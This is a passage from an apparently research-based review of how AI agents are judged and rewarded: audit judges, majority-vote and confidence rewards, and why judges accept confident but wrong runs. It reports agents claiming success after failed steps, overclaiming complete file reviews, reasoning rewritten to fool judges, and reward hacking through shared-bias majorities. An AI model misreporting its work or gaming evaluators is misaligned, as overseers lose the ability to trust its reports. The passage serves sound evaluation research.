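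Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. Wang and colleagues examined runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 errors were false fails. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were false passes, often because the judges accepted incomplete work or overlooked a condition, such as a request for the *nearest* car park. Both models also accepted some runs because the final screen looked right. The invoice company needs to know whether its auditor is more likely to approve a partial reconciliation or reject an unusual but correct file.

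More accurate judges also ranked agents more faithfully. Wang and colleagues compared each of the 30 judges' rankings of 24 combinations of agent and benchmark with the ranking from human labels. Across the judges, the faithfulness of the ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successful and failed runs, 0.89 with plain accuracy, and zero with precision. A very strict judge can have high precision and still rank agents badly because it rejects many good runs.

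These correlations may overstate how well a judge can choose between two versions of one agent. The 24 combinations include easy and hard benchmarks, and a judge needs little skill to rank an agent's results on an easy benchmark above those on a hard one. Two versions of the invoice agent would work on the same folders and might differ by only a few successes.

### Audits as training rewards

Wang and colleagues also trained a phone agent four times, changing only the source of the reward. One source was AndroidWorld's own program, which checks the phone's final state. The other three were the simple judge running on three different models.

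| Source of reward | Accuracy against human labels | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Agents trained with more accurate rewards had higher success rates, but AndroidWorld's checker also graded the trained agents, which favours the first row. Of the other three judges, GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% against Qwen's 80.2%. This suggests that false passes do more damage in training than false failures. The evidence is weak because the table uses the best point in each training run. At the end of training, the two agents were tied on the full set of tasks.

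AgentEvolver's judge gives a run zero if any step is unrelated to the task, invented or repeated without a clear reason. Otherwise, it scores correct solutions high and incorrect ones low, adjusting for efficiency and mistakes along the way. These rules discourage aimless work, but they combine the quality of the process and the outcome in one score. For example, an invoice agent that produced a perfect file could get zero because it reread every delivery note as a precaution.

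The judge also has a reference solution for each task. An agent explores the environment, then a model writes tasks that the exploration has already solved and extracts the essential steps of each solution. The system runs each solution and discards tasks whose solutions fail. This confirms that the steps can be carried out, but not that they answer the question exactly. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, a judge without scoring rules or reference solutions barely improved the agent. Adding the rules helped considerably, and adding the solutions brought performance close to that achieved by training on tasks written by people.

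AgentEvolver is therefore weak evidence that auditing works without a reference, but its method of finding the solution before writing the task is useful. The invoice company could decide which payments and holds are correct, then create a folder of documents to match. An auditor would have a reference for that folder, but the invented documents may lack the odd freight charges and illegible scans that make real folders difficult.

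### Choosing between an audit and a comparison

An audit is better than a comparison when the company needs to know what went wrong in a run, because a comparison may identify only the difference that decided the winner. If both runs ignored a credit note, that error doesn't help the judge choose between them, so the judge may not mention it. An audit also suits very long runs, because the auditor reads only one run and can check one criterion at a time against the relevant part of the log.

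When most runs get the same verdict, a comparison is more useful than an audit for choosing between two versions of the agent. If both output files pass the audit, only a comparison can show that one gives clearer reasons for its holds.

Payment requires an absolute standard, but the chance that an accepted run is good depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the auditor wrongly rejects 9% of good runs and wrongly accepts 9% of bad ones. If the agent reconciles 36 of the 40 folders correctly, the auditor will accept about 33 good runs and probably no bad ones. If the agent gets only 4 right, the auditor will accept about 4 good runs and 3 bad ones. If the company knows these error rates, it can correct its estimate of the overall success rate, but it still won't know which of the 7 accepted runs are bad.

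## Using agreement among repeated runs

In an audit, a judge assesses one run at a time. The company can also run the invoice agent on the same folder several times and compare the results. If four runs pay a supplier $600 and one pays $1,000, the majority answer is $600, and no judge has to read the runs. A developer can use the majority answer as the final one, or train the model by rewarding runs that match it.

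The developer first has to group the runs that reached the same answer, which is easy for a single number but harder for a whole file. If each of ten decisions independently matches the most common choice in 95% of runs, all ten match in only 60%. Voting on each invoice separately avoids this problem but can produce a file that matches none of the runs. Suppose that, of five runs, two deduct a $100 credit note from invoice A, two from invoice B and one from invoice C. For each invoice, most runs made no deduction, so the combined file omits the credit note. The company should therefore rerun its checks on the combined file.

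### What a vote amplifies

Voting on repeated answers became common after Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022. The method has a model write several chains of reasoning for one question, then picks the most common final answer, without changing the model.

Suppose there are two possible answers and each run is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority of five runs is right with probability

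$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 20% | 6% | under 0.1% |

Voting strengthens whatever the agent already tends to do, and more runs strengthen it further.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of a vote into chance and bias. A chance error occurs when the winner among $m$ runs differs from the answer the model gives most often in the long run. With two possible answers, the probability of this is at most $e^{-2m(p-1/2)^2}$, where $p$ is the probability that a single run gives the more frequent answer, so it shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. Bias occurs when the model's most frequent answer is itself wrong. Extra runs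 don't reduce bias, and a developer generally can't detect it without outside information.

For example, suppose the invoice agent is right 80% of the time on 30 folders and 20% of the time on the other 10. One run per folder gets 26 right on average, and a vote among five runs gets about 29. Adding more runs can't raise the expected total above 30. On the 10 hard folders, voting reduces the expected number right from 2 to 0.6.

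Voting works best when wrong runs give different answers. Suppose each run is right only 40% of the time, but no two wrong runs ever agree. The right answer then wins outright if it appears at least twice in five runs, which happens 66% of the time, compared with 32% when there are only two possible answers. Voting therefore helps more with an agent that miscopies digits, because its mistakes vary, than with one that ignores delivery notes and pays for all 100 chairs every time.

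Shared mistakes also make agreement less informative. If five runs with two possible answers are independent and each is right 60% of the time, a unanimous answer is right 88% of the time. Suppose instead that on half of the folders something in the documents, such as a misleading scan, leads all five runs to the same answer, which is still right 60% of the time. The majority is then right 64% of the time, compared with 68% for fully independent runs, and a unanimous answer is right only 62% of the time, barely more often than a single run. Starting each run afresh keeps one run from copying another, but all five still use the same model and read the same scan.

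### Training on the majority answer

Earlier self-training methods fine-tuned a model on the reasoning that led to its majority answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, instead uses the majority vote to set rewards. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common answer becomes the label. The system then trains the model on 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. It takes new votes as training proceeds, so the labels can improve with the model.

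Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly. The model trained on the test questions without their answers, but it also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

Some of the gain may come from giving a final answer more often, rather than from better mathematics. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% after training, while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, it did worse on these problems than on medium ones, which suggests that it often failed to finish or state an answer it could work out.

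Zuo and colleagues also explain how training can succeed when many labels are wrong. Suppose the right total for a folder is $600. Out of ten runs, three give $1,000, one gives $600, and the other six each give a different wrong total. The most common answer, $1,000, becomes the label, but those six runs still correctly receive a reward of 0. On AIME 2024, the initial labels were right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct.

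That 92% is only about five percentage points better than giving every answer a reward of 0, which would have been about 87% accurate because the untrained model was right about 13% of the time. In the invoice example, only wrong runs earn a reward, even though one run is correct.

### Weak majorities and decisive wrong ones

The training algorithm can make this worse. GRPO, which TTRL uses, subtracts the average reward for a question from each run's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share $f$ of the runs gave the winning answer, each of those runs ends up with a rescaled reward of

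$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

Each run that gives the majority answer gets a weight of 0.33 when 90% of runs agree and 1.53 when only 30% do. As Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Consensus Lies?*, training therefore reinforces each of these runs more strongly when the majority is weak.

The SCRL method rewards an answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. With eight runs, that means at least three votes and a lead of at least two. SCRL also penalises answers that are both rare and written with above-average uncertainty, on the reasoning that recognising a bad answer is easier than identifying the right one.

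With 32 answers per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks after SCRL and 41.6% after TTRL. Most of that difference comes from Minerva, where TTRL's accuracy fell sharply during training. On the other four benchmarks, SCRL averaged 2.8 points higher. A smaller model did slightly worse on Minerva with SCRL than with TTRL.

Thresholds can't filter out a wrong answer that a large majority of runs give. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 0.8%. During training, the share of runs that gave the majority answer rose towards 100%, which would have looked like steady progress to a developer who tracked only agreement. But the labels remained almost entirely wrong, and accuracy fell to zero.

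*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that every method it tested that takes rewards from the model itself eventually collapsed, whatever the settings. The paper attributes both the gains and the collapse to these rewards amplifying the model's existing preferences. That helps when the preferences are mostly right, so the paper still recommends such rewards for adapting a model to a particular set of test questions.

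### Rewarding each turn without a verifier

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which of an agent's searches helped. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, use agreement among final answers to reward individual turns. Their method, SIOP, has four steps:

1. The agent answers a question four times, searching Wikipedia as it goes. A separate language model groups answers that imply each other, so "25 May 1965" and "May 25, 1965" count as one.
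2. Each group $c$ gets a weight $q(c)$ proportional to $m(c)\,e^{\eta r(c)}$. Here $m(c)$ is the group's share of the runs, and $r(c)$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the retrieved documents support its answer. The constant $\eta$ is 1 in the experiments.
3. After every turn $t$, the system measures how probable the agent's model finds the group's answers, given the run so far. This is the support, $\tilde p_t(c)$.
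4. The turn's reward is the change in support, scaled by the group's weight:

$$r_t = q(c)\big[\log \tilde p_t(c) - \log \tilde p_{t-1}(c)\big].$$

The last turn also earns a bonus of half the group's weight.

In the paper's worked example, the agent has to find the birthday of Zeinab Jammeh's husband. The group with the right date has a weight of 0.70.

| Point in the run | Support for the date | Reward for the turn |
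|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.147 | – |
| After the first search | 0.019 | −1.45 |
| After the second search | 0.025 | +0.20 |
| After the final answer | 0.810 | +2.79 |

The last reward is $0.70 \times \ln(0.810/0.025)$, or about 2.43, plus the bonus of 0.35, with a small rounding difference. The paper's full formula would also halve the first term, but the worked figures don't. The first search earned a negative reward because its top result was an irrelevant biography, although its other results named the husband, whom the agent needed to identify. This penalty does limited harm because SIOP also credits each turn with the rewards of later turns, which brings the first search's total to 1.54 before rescaling.

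Hu and colleagues compared SIOP with TTRL, EMPO (which rewards an answer based on the size of its group) and ordinary training on known answers. They measured average exact-match accuracy on seven question sets.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| EMPO | 35.3% | 37.7% |
| SIOP | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| GRPO with known answers | 37.1% | 38.8% |

The differences are small, and the comparison doesn't include the untrained models. For the 4B model, SIOP's lead over EMPO depends on one question set, 2WikiMultiHopQA. On the other six, EMPO averages 36.2% and SIOP 35.9%, although SIOP stays ahead on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. SIOP's turn-by-turn scoring made each training step take 23% longer.

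An appendix on reward hacking acknowledges that many runs may converge on a wrong answer because they share a bias. The proposed defence is the evidence score, which can let a well-supported minority overtake a poorly supported majority. If $m_s$ and $m_r$ are the shares of the majority and the minority, this happens when

$$r(\text{minority}) - r(\text{majority}) > \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{m_s}{m_r}.$$

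With the settings used in the experiments, the defence is weak. Evidence can't overturn a 3–1 split, because the evidence gap would have to exceed $\ln 3$ (about 1.10) and it can't be larger than 1. Even with perfect evidence for the minority and none for the majority, the majority keeps 52% of the weight. Evidence can break a 2–2 tie, or overturn a 2–1–1 split if the gap exceeds about 0.69. If all four runs agree, their answer gets a weight of 1 whatever the documents contain. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that evidence may be unable to reverse a lopsided majority. Removing the evidence score lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points, so the score probably helps, but they don't measure how often it corrects a confident wrong answer.

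### The model's own confidence as a reward

A developer can also reward confidence directly, without taking a vote. A common measure is entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token. For a response of $T$ tokens, the average entropy is

$$\bar h = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\pi_t(v)\log\pi_t(v),$$

where $\pi_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. A choice between two tokens at 50% each has an entropy of 0.69, and one at 99% and 1% has 0.06. RENT, the method in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), rewards low entropy. Intuitor, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses a related measure called self-certainty as its only reward, on the grounds that higher confidence often goes with correct answers.

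Wang and colleagues tested both RENT and TTRL on 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Counting their results gives:

| Reward | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell | Training collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 7 | 12 | 11 |

RENT used only eight answers per question, compared with 32 for TTRL. The results also come from the end of training. Stopping earlier might have avoided some of the losses, but a developer without labels wouldn't know when to stop.

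Confidence is useful as a warning only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The evidence on whether confidence rewards improve calibration is mixed. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) ranks a model's chains of reasoning by its confidence in the final answer, trains on the ranking, and reports better calibration. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that optimisation can increasingly detach confidence from correctness. The collapsed AIME 2025 run is an extreme case of this detachment if agreement counts as a measure of confidence.

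These findings are compatible. Before training, a model's confidence may help predict its success. *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) finds that even robots succeed more often with action sequences their model rates as more probable, but it concludes that raw confidence is inadequate as a reward by itself. Once training rewards confidence, a model can raise its score by becoming surer of the answers it already gives. The invoice company could therefore use confidence to decide which runs to check first, but it shouldn't train the agent to be more confident.

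### Choosing folders to inspect

Disagreement is more useful than agreement because it shows where the agent's behaviour is unstable. If an accountant has time to check only a few of the 40 folders, those with the most evenly split votes are a good place to start. Pan and colleagues' harness loop also looks for disagreements between repeated runs. A split doesn't always mean an error, because some tasks have several valid answers. *MS-TTRL* (2026) tries to handle such tasks by preserving different answers during training. Runs may disagree about a small freight surcharge, for example, only because the company has no rule for it.

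The accountant should also check some unanimous folders at random, because checking only split votes would miss the folders where every run is wrong. In the earlier example with shared mistakes, five runs per folder would produce a wrong majority on about 14 of the 40 folders, and about 8 of those would be unanimous.

For the same reason, agreement is a poor score for comparing skills. A skill that made the agent hold every invoice would produce perfect agreement, even though valid invoices would go unpaid.

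When runs disagree, evidence from outside the model should count for more than another vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to mathematics. A model writes a program to check each answer, a code interpreter runs it, and each answer that passes gets extra votes. Suppose three invoice runs pay $1,000 and two pay $600. If only the $600 runs pass the check and each verified run counts as three votes, $600 wins by 6 to 3. The result still depends on what the program tests, and a program that multiplies 100 chairs by $10 without reading the delivery note would confirm the $1,000 payment.

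## Why auditors pass confident but wrong runs

Suppose the invoice agent has to deduct a $100 credit note from a $1,000 payment. It runs a script to change the amount, but the script stops with an error and the output file still shows $1,000. The agent doesn't try again, and its final message says, "I've deducted the credit note, and all totals agree." The auditor reads this message and passes the run.

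Here an action failed, the agent fluently reported success, and the auditor believed the report. Advani calls an agent's untrue claim of completion a false success. It becomes a false pass when an auditor accepts it. Auditors accept false claims for several reasons, so a remedy that prevents one false pass may not prevent another.

### How often judges of web agents were wrong

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve judges with human experts on 1,302 runs. In these runs, four models used websites for tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and office administration. Six web-agent researchers labelled the runs as successes or failures. On a sample of the runs, a second expert gave the same label 89.3% of the time.

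No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one accepted had failed. GPT-4o was the most precise, at 69.8%, when it read the text of the final web page along with the agent's actions and reasoning. Lù and colleagues don't report accuracy, but their percentages for WebArena, one of their five benchmarks, are enough to calculate it. This GPT-4o judge accepted 151 of the 310 WebArena runs, 45 of them wrongly. Its accuracy was about 81%, and it accepted 24% of the failed runs and rejected 11% of the successful ones.

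The judge overestimated one agent's success rate more than the other's. According to the experts, the agent running on GPT-4o succeeded on 42.3% of the WebArena tasks and the one running on Qwen2.5-VL on 33.3%. The judge's figures were 50.0% and 52.6%, so a developer who relied on them would have chosen the worse agent.

These models are now old, and current judges may do better. The individual mistakes are still instructive:

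- An agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.
- An agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row and wrote that this was the right product. The judge, which had no screenshot, agreed.
- A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had bought it.
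- An agent found the travel time a user wanted, then reported the task as impossible instead of answering. The judge saw the travel time on the screen and passed the run.

### Taking the agent's account as evidence

In the search-filter case, as in the invoice example, the judge treated the agent's statement as if it were an observation. The cleanest test for this is to keep the agent's actions the same and change only what the agent says about them.

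*Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrites agents' stated reasoning and describes several cases in which judges then gave the explanation more weight than the actions. In one, an agent had selected 31 March as a check-in date instead of 30 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the original run as a failure but passed the version whose reasoning gave the selected date as 30 March. In Advani's preliminary test of the same kind on customer service runs, rewriting honest admissions of failure as confident claims of completion changed the verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases.

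In Advani's main experiment, five models tried to tell false successes from real ones. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.576 with the full transcript and 0.640 without the agent's closing message, the best result for any model and prompt. A checklist didn't help Sonnet. Adding the benchmark's complete task specification, which the agent hadn't seen, raised its score to only 0.632.

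The agent's closing message influenced the judges. Among failed runs, they gave completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent closed confidently than when it admitted failure. An agent that reports failure has usually failed, so the judges were right to take admissions seriously, but they were wrong to treat a confident closing as good evidence of success.

An auditor with tools could check the output file instead of believing the message, but it may check the facts and still defer to someone else's verdict, as Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) show in *Grounded but Not Immune*. They gave four models each run, along with tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. Each model first judged every run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then judged the run three more times with a note that a domain expert had reviewed it and confidently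 reached the opposite verdict.

The false notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the dataset. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the run because of a note that described the move as incomplete. A panel of three models compared the judge's behaviour with and without the note. It classified 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals, and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, as cases where the judge had reached the right conclusion and then overruled it. Opus was also on the panel, so these percentages aren't entirely independent evidence.

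Notes that stated something as fact influenced judges more than notes that asked them to check something, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". An agent's closing message is also usually a definite statement of fact, but it probably influences judges less than an expert's note does, because the note's effect was about half as large when Brown and colleagues placed it among the agent's own messages. On four of the five datasets, notes pushed judges towards failing good runs more easily than towards passing bad ones. The experiment therefore shows that judges defer to a stated verdict, but not that they generally lean towards passing.

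### Faults outside the auditor's view

An auditor can't detect an error that leaves no trace in what it reads. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated refund desk to measure how misleading the results can be when developers overlook this. A script handles each request correctly, and a program then copies the run and adds one fault. Because every faulty run has a correct original, a developer can check whether the auditor objected because of the fault or would have objected anyway.

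Let $v(\tau)$ be 1 if the judge reports a fault in run $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ faulty runs $\tau_i$ with clean originals $\tau_i^0$, paired discrimination is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[v(\tau_i) - v(\tau_i^0)\big].$$

A judge that flags 70% of the faulty runs and 70% of their clean originals has a $\Delta$ of 0, because its flags don't distinguish the two. If the faulty runs count as failures and the originals as successes, $\Delta$ equals $1-f-g$, which is also the factor that multiplies the agent's true success rate in the formula for the reported pass rate. When that factor is zero, the reported pass rate doesn't depend on how often the agent succeeds.

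Mohammadi tested the model Qwen2.5-14B in two ways. In one, it received only the request and the final reply, and judged the reply. In the other, it received the whole run and had to check each step. The test used 50 runs with each kind of fault and 100 clean runs.

| Fault | Does the reply change? | Flagged by the reply-only judge | Reply-only judge's $\Delta$ | Flagged by the step-checking judge |
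|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the refund policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% |
| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% |

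The step-checking judge flagged none of the clean runs, and the reply-only judge flagged 33% of them. The reply-only judge flagged the same replies when the refund was right, but a developer without the clean originals might conclude that it catches three-quarters of wrong refunds. Rerunning it on the same input with a newer version of the software that hosts the model cut its flag rate on the four invisible faults to 20–26%, but $\Delta$ was still zero.

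A low rate of false passes can be just as uninformative. An 8-billion-parameter model that checked each step missed only 1% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every clean one.

A judge that sees the whole run can still miss faults if it isn't told to check each step. When Mohammadi gave the 14-billion-parameter model every step but asked it only to judge the reply, $\Delta$ on the four invisible faults was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it had to check each step. With the reply-only instruction, the model still caught every wrong or unchecked refund, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent skipped the refund policy.

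The invoice company would have the same problem with an auditor that reads only the output file. If all the goods arrived, the file would be the same whether or not the agent checked the delivery notes, so the company wouldn't learn about the skipped checks until a delivery fell short.

### Details missed in full view

Both judges could, however, see the invented promises in the last row of the table. One reply ended with a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, which no earlier step mentioned. The step-checking judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

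The auditor missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. In 39 of those cases its explanation discussed the reply, and in 11 it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. Whether it caught a promise depended heavily on the wording. It flagged a promised voucher in all 8 runs but flagged the other three promises in only 1 of 42 runs.

These runs were short, so length can't explain the misses. Judges in other tests did worse on very long runs, which give an auditor more places to overlook a detail. But a judge can also miss a detail in a single sentence while checking something else. In the cereal case, the judge checked the choice of product and overlooked the word "buy".

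Omissions are probably the hardest details to notice, because the record contains no step to object to. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. A program that lists unopened required files would catch this, but an auditor that only looks for mistakes in the logged steps could easily miss it.

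### Errors that the auditor shares with the agent

An auditor may also accept a bad run because it would have made the same mistake. If the agent interprets "net 30" on an invoice as a 30% discount, an auditor running on the same model may do the same and approve the payment.

There is a hint of this in Mohammadi's study, which used the same Qwen model as the judge and as the agent handling 60 refund requests. A rule-based checker found that 13 runs were faulty, all because the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of them, although in the same round of tests it had caught 44 of 50 early stops created by the fault-making program. In the 7 runs it passed, the agent looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution.

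That is the confident failure from the invoice example, but the cause is uncertain. The program's early stops are much easier to recognise as unfinished, because they ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request. Somebody would have to give the same 13 runs to judges based on other models to tell whether the cause is shared blind spots or harder cases.

There is firmer evidence that repeated audits by one model share errors. Mohammadi also took a majority vote among three judgements of each run. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three judgements had flagged the run. More votes from the same model would probably not catch many of those 32.

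### Preferences for a familiar style or a longer run

Judges can favour a run for its writing as well as its position. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own output, and other researchers have found a preference for long or polished answers. If these preferences carry over to audits, an auditor might favour an agent based on the same model, or one that describes its work at length. But most of this research concerns single responses, and there is little evidence on whole runs.

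Brown and colleagues found that the false notes overturned fewer of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts than of Opus 4.7's on two datasets of programming and command-line tasks. Sonnet had produced the runs in both datasets, so they consider the result consistent with self-preference. But a model can keep a correct verdict without favouring the run, and Sonnet may instead find its own work easier to follow.

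The results of Lù and colleagues don't suggest self-preference. Their GPT-4o judge overestimated the GPT-4o agent's success rate on WebArena by 8 percentage points, compared with 9 for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent and 19 for the Qwen2.5-VL agent.

Nobody has clearly shown that judges favor longer runs when auditing agents. Advani reports that judges of AppWorld runs took long sequences of actions as a sign of completion, and counts their AUROC of at most 0.54 as a failure. But every run in that test had failed, and the runs differed only in whether the agent admitted it, so a perfect judge would have rejected them all and scored about 0.5. Quinn and colleagues found no preference for length in their customer service runs. Neither of the two judges they compared passed any of the 17 longest failed runs, while one of them passed 5 of the 18 shortest. Longer runs may contain more visible errors,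 though, so this result doesn't rule out a preference for length.

### Building a rubric from labelled failures

If confident messages mislead judges, a rubric might point the judges to better evidence. Quinn and colleagues' system, RubricForge, writes such a rubric from examples. It starts with a generic rubric and has a model judge some labelled runs. It then shows the model the runs it misjudged, along with their true outcomes, and the model rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success and failure. RubricForge keeps the version whose judgments best match a separate set of labels and uses it unchanged from then on.

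For customer service, this produced five criteria, one of which requires the agent to fulfil the request with the user's explicit confirmation. The small model Qwen2.5-7B served as both agent and judge, and the test used 62 new runs.

| | Generic rubric | RubricForge |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs passed, out of 52 | 9 (17.3%) | 6 (11.5%) |
| Successful runs rejected, out of 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 62 | 45 (72.6%) | 48 (77.4%) |

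This is a reduction of one third in false passes, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half as many. The two rubrics gave different verdicts on only three runs. RubricForge was right about all three, but if the rubrics were equally accurate, all three would favor the same one a quarter of the time by chance. The reported $p$-value for the difference in agreement is 0.248. On a simulated shopping benchmark, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

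The three runs do show what a better rubric could catch. In one, a flight-booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent reported a successful booking. The generic rubric passed the run with high confidence. RubricForge correctly failed it, but named authentication as the violated criterion, so a developer who followed that diagnosis would have wasted effort fixing the agent's login procedure.

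Neither rubric made the judge good enough to approve work. Only two of the eight runs that RubricForge accepted had succeeded, or 25%, compared with 16% of all the test runs. A judge that rejected everything would have been right on 52 of the 62 runs and had no false passes, so a low false-pass rate is meaningless without the false-fail rate.

RubricForge also used 111 labelled customer service runs to write and select the rubric. Without labels, it has only the generic rubric it started with. Quinn and colleagues leave open whether a larger model would benefit more or less from the new criteria.

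### Does a false pass always cost more?

In Quinn and colleagues' own results, RubricForge rejected eight of ten successful runs. With those results, a developer would need 31 runs on average for each good one that RubricForge accepted, and would also accept three bad ones. This suggests that retries are a larger burden than Quinn and colleagues assume when they argue that a false fail "merely costs a retry."

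A retry also has to be safe. If the agent has already issued a refund, a second attempt may issue it again. The retry must also have a real chance of getting a different verdict. An auditor that rejects a correct but unusual reconciliation will probably reject it again, unless the agent switches to a more familiar method.

Even if a false pass does more harm than a false rejection, a developer has to consider how many of each a change would cause. Suppose that under a stricter rubric, the auditor passes 20% of failed runs instead of 30%, but rejects 30% of successful runs instead of 10%.

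| Agent's true success rate | False passes per 100 runs | False fails per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 → 16 | 2 → 6 |
| 90% | 3 → 2 | 9 → 27 |

With the weak agent, the stricter rubric prevents eight false passes but adds four false fails, so it is worthwhile if a false pass costs more than half as much as a false fail. With the strong agent, it prevents one false pass but adds 18 false fails, so a false pass would have to cost more than 18 times as much. That might be true if the company pays a $50,000 invoice twice and can't recover the money. It is less likely for a $40 invoice, where holding a valid payment could cost more than $40 in staff time and late fees. The claim is therefore reasonable for large, irreversible payments, but not as a general rule.

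### Remedies and their limits

The different causes call for different changes to the audit.

| Cause | Remedy | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor believes the agent's account | Remove the agent's messages and reasoning, and show tool results | Tool results that are themselves incomplete or misleading |
| The fault is outside the auditor's view | Show the full log and ask for a check of each step | Events that the log doesn't record |
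| The auditor overlooks a visible detail | Ask about one requirement at a time, and check each claim in the final reply separately | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| The auditor shares the agent's errors | Use a different model, or have a program recompute the result | Mistakes common to many models, or errors in the source documents |
| The auditor prefers a certain style or length | Put both runs in the same plain format | Preferences about the actions themselves |

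Removing the agent's messages is easy, but a message can be part of the work. If a customer needs a correct explanation of a refund, the auditor has to read the explanation. It can do so in a separate step, after using the log to establish what happened. Mohammadi's results suggest this step would be useful, but the study didn't test it.

Brown and colleagues tested four defences against the false notes, using Sonnet 4.6. They also counted how often a note corrected a verdict that the judge had got wrong without it.

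| Defence | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line warning the judge not to defer to a stated verdict | 5% | 12% |
| Cite an observed artifact for every requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Advice distilled from the judge's earlier runs | 8% | 13% |
| A second pass that overturns poorly supported fail verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning worked best. If a judge would assess 80 of 100 runs correctly on its own, adding a contradictory note to every run would reduce that to 72, or to 78 if the judge also received the warning. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note it had to counter, so it may work less well against other misleading text.

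Requiring citations barely helped. This is a reason to be cautious about the invoice rubric that asks for an observation with every verdict, because a judge can cite real evidence and still interpret it to fit the answer it was given. Strict demands for evidence can also make judges fail runs that succeeded. Wang and colleagues, who studied phone agents, found that some judges rejected completed deletions and posts because no screenshot explicitly confirmed them.

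Telling the auditor to investigate more is unlikely to be enough either. The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts slightly more often when they took more steps. The correlation was weak, and difficult runs may have caused both the extra steps and the reversals, but there was no sign that extra steps helped the judges keep correct verdicts.

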